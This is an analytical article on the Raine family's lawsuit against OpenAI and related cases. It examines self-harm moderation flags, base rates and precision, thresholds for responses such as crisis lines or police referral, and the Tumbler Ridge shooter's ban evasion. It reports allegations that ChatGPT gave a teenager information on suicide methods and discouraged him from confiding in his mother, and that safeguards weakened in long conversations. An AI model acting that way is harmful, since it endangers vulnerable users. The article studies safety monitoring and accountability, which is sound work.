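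## The Raine lawsuit and flags that led to no intervention

A canary release that lasts a few days can't reveal a harm that takes months to develop. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, over months. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents say OpenAI's filter flagged hundreds of his messages and nobody intervened.

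### The 377 flags

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC prepared in October 2025, says OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent for self-harm, violence and other categories. The system allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. According to the complaint, flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT did refuse to draw a public figure for him.

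If that's right, the filter was in effect running in observe-only mode for self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm until May 2024, when the company instead instructed it to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. There is also a safety argument for it, since someone in distress who gets a flat refusal may have nobody else to talk to.

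According to the complaint, the system scored messages in real time, but the complaint's account of the flags doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. It attributes one score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores any text a developer sends it. If the lawyers got the 377 flags by running Adam's messages through that service after his death, the flags would show what the filter could detect, but not what OpenAI had on record while he was alive. OpenAI's internal logs could show whether the system flagged the messages at the time.

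The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation as saying that the service detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, and it means little when harmful items are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a filter that never flagged anything would be about 99.95% accurate.

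### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes another part of the response, in which OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT.

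Both sides agree that ChatGPT suggested Adam reach out for help, but his family alleges that it then carried on with the conversation, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, so outsiders can't check either account.

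The case has no outcome in sight. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would subject OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) adds that courts haven't settled whether constitutional free speech protection covers a chatbot's output.

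Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful.

### What the flags can show

If the scores come from OpenAI's own log, its system detected the content increasingly often. This would make it hard for the company to argue that it had no warning.

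The flags don't show what Adam intended. A score of 90% is the classifier's confidence that a message belongs in the self-harm category, not a 90% chance that the writer will attempt suicide. Some people write about suicide because they are grieving, studying psychology or worried about a friend, and many who do have suicidal thoughts never act on them.

The flags also don't show what caused Adam Raine's death. The same flags could appear whether a chatbot deepened a user's despair or only received messages about it. ChatGPT's replies are better evidence of the cause, so the sealed transcripts matter more than the number of flags. Even the transcripts can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had ended the conversations or alerted someone.

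OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals has a similar weakness, because it measures responses and not their effects. Matching the referrals to the flags would be more informative, since it would show how many flagged messages got a referral and what ChatGPT wrote next. If a user keeps returning with the same thoughts after dozens of referrals, the referrals probably aren't enough, which is a reason to try something else.

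### From single scores to a pattern

According to the complaint, Adam uploaded his last image a few hours before his mother found him, and it scored 0% for self-harm. A filter that scores each item separately can't use the months of earlier messages. An operator who kept a running count for each account would have treated the image as part of a crisis, whatever its score.

A run of flags also helps rule out random errors. Suppose a user sends 300 messages a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, as in the running example. That user would get about one false flag a week and, if the errors were independent, almost never 20. But the errors may share a cause. A novelist writing about suicide could get 20 false flags every week for a year because the filter consistently misclassifies the purpose of the writing.

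The rise in Adam's flags is hard to interpret because he was also using ChatGPT much more. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, puts his use at a few dozen chats a day in January and 300 a day in April. His use grew roughly eightfold, about as much as the flags did, so the filter may have flagged nearly the same share of his messages throughout.

The same summary says that the share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. In April that would be about 50 chats a day, but the filter was flagging only a little over 20 messages a week. Either the lawyers counted much more broadly than the filter did, or the filter missed most of what they found. Anyone deciding whether to help Adam needed to consider the total as well as the share. A teenager who spends nearly four hours a day with a chatbot, as the complaint says he did by March,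 and writes about self-harm several times a day needs attention even if most of his messages are about something else.

The complaint says GPT-4o scored 100% when OpenAI tested how it handled single requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with multi-turn conversations. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

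An operator could send an account to a trained reviewer once its weekly flags pass some limit, but reviewers also make mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and closed it in August 2025, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. Police arrested him the following January, and he faced charges that included communicating bomb threats.

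### The missing denominator

The complaint describes one user who died. To judge what OpenAI should have done with such flags, we also need to know how many other users show similar signs.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure. The estimate gives a rough idea of how many people a good filter would flag, though it isn't a count of users whom the moderation system flagged.

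In an interview a month earlier, Altman had roughly estimated how many ChatGPT users die by suicide. He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, which suggests that 1,500 of them are users. This estimate is based on the assumption that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. It doesn't show that those users had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide, although *News Alert* describes them that way.

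Even if all 1,500 had shown signs of planning that week, they would be one in 800 of the 1.2 million:

1,500 / 1,200,000 = 1/800

The share is lower if many of them never mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and it could be higher if people at risk are more likely than others to use a chatbot. Either way, a filter that perfectly identified everyone with these signs would have a precision of about 0.1% in predicting death within the week.

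The signs are still informative. Altman's figure implies about one death per 530,000 users each week, so the risk among users who show signs of planning could be more than 600 times the average. The weekly figure also understates the risk to someone whose crisis continues. If people typically showed these signs for ten weeks, each would be in ten weekly counts, and up to one in 80 would die during that time.

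Precision also depends on what a flag is meant to identify. Most of the 1.2 million people won't die by suicide, and a flag will almost always be wrong as a prediction of death. But a large share of them are probably in distress and could use some support, so the same flag may usually be right if it is meant to identify people who need help.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of the response

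A risk of one in 800 may seem too low to act on, but that depends on the action. Let p be the chance that a person will die without a response, e the share of those deaths that the response would prevent, L the harm of a death, and c the average cost of responding to one person, including any distress it causes. The response does more good than harm if

p × e × L > c

or, rearranged, if p is greater than c / (eL). The cheaper the response, the lower the risk at which it becomes worthwhile.

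The table applies three responses to all 1.2 million people. The effectiveness figures are invented for illustration.

| Response | Share of the 1,500 deaths prevented | Deaths prevented each week | People contacted for each death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line's number | 1% | 15 | 80,000 |
| Offer a call with a counsellor | 10% | 150 | 8,000 |
| Send the police | 20% | 300 | 4,000 |

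Showing someone a crisis line number (988 in the United States) takes almost no effort, and most people who don't need it can ignore it. It would be worth doing even if it helped far fewer people than the table assumes. Police visits prevent the most deaths in this example, but police would have to make 1.2 million of them a week. If even one visit in 4,000 led to a death, perhaps because a frightened person panicked, the visits would cause as many deaths as they prevented. They would also make other people afraid to confide in the chatbot.

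An operator therefore needs several thresholds for the same filter, with a stronger response at each. The pattern of flags over time helps to set the higher thresholds. Suppose that a rising number of flags picked out 12,000 of the 1.2 million people, and that this group would include 300 of the 1,500 deaths. The risk in the group would be one in 40, and counsellors who reached everyone in it would prevent 30 deaths, or one for every 400 people called. Human review would also be manageable, because at five minutes per account, reading 12,000 accounts would take 1,000 hours a week, compared with 100,000 hours for all 1.2 million.

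The low precision of suicide flags is a good reason not to call the police about every one, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. OpenAI points to the referrals as action it took. It is harder to say whether the company should have done more as Adam's flags accumulated, such as ending conversations about methods, having a person review the account, or contacting a parent. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

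### A flag that staff did read in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account months earlier.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, but the company decided against it. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and considered a referral to police, but said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

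In this case the filter flagged her activity, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned her account. But the ban only stopped her from using that account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI learned of the other account only after police had named her. A ban does little to protect other people if the user can come back or doesn't need the chatbot to carry out an attack.

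OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it avoided going further because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Those concerns are legitimate, but a threshold that requires imminence will exclude almost any warning that comes eight months ahead, however serious. In February 2025, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to try to prevent "imminent real-world harm". The Raines' side makes a similar objection to that instruction, because Adam's crisis had lasted for months.

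Whether OpenAI should have called the police before the massacre depends partly on how many similar accounts it reviewed. If it had banned 1,000 people that year for comparable posts and one of them went on to kill, reporting all 1,000 might well have been justified. If it had banned 100,000 and reported them all, the police would have had to investigate 99,999 people who killed nobody, and might not have given this case much attention.

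No one knows what a report would have changed, either. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report about gun violence might have made them take those concerns more seriously, or they might have treated it the same way as the earlier ones.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says the province alleges that OpenAI failed to warn police after flagging the chats.

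### Changes at OpenAI and in the law

After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would strengthen its rules on contacting the police, set up a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement, and get better at detecting banned users who return. Solomon also asked the company to review cases it had flagged earlier. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to join British Columbia in calling for a national standard on when AI companies must report users.

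For suicide risk, OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September 2025. If its system detects that a teenager may be in danger, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. This is a stronger step than a helpline message but a much milder one than a police visit. It works only for families that have linked their accounts, and *News Alert* calls the controls ineffective. The Raines also want compulsory age checks and an automatic end to any conversation about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

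One of the 33 coordinated suits concerns a death that occurred after these changes. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, says his 15-year-old son Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in March 2026 and died the following month. He alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If this is true, the newer safeguards can fail, but one case can't show whether they fail less often than the old ones.

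California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, companies must also report how many referrals they made in the previous year. Like a count of triggers, that number could rise without any change in users' distress, for example if the same few people see the message every day. Surveying a sample of users afterwards, with their consent, would show much more about whether the referrals helped.

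### A duty to act on a logged warning

A log can put on record a risk that a company might otherwise have overlooked. Courts have long placed duties on some professionals who receive warnings. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

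Flags on a chatbot user's messages may sit in a database that nobody reads, whereas a therapist knows the patient. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of a patient during a conversation, but a chatbot doesn't. He thinks companies need a separate system to detect dangerous users, and expects any such system to make mistakes. As examples, he cited parents who were investigated for child abuse after automated systems reported bathtub photos, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists.

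Privacy also matters for safety, because someone who fears that a frank message will bring the police may stop confiding in the chatbot and never see the helpline number. In 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Harm to others is different because the possible victims haven't agreed to the risk and usually can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

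Researchers who run silent medical trials also have to decide whether to disclose hidden warnings, but their patients are already under a clinician's care. A teenager alone with a chatbot may have nobody else who knows they are in danger. A filter that flags the danger without intervening therefore needs a working fallback, as did Uber's software, which detected a hazard but withheld braking.

A duty based only on what a company has logged would give it a reason to log less. An operator that switched off its self-harm filter would have no record of ignored warnings, but its users would be no safer. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring large chatbot services to look for signs of suicide and violence, and to decide in advance how to respond to each level of warning. An auditor could then check a random sample of flagged accounts to see whether the company had responded as planned.
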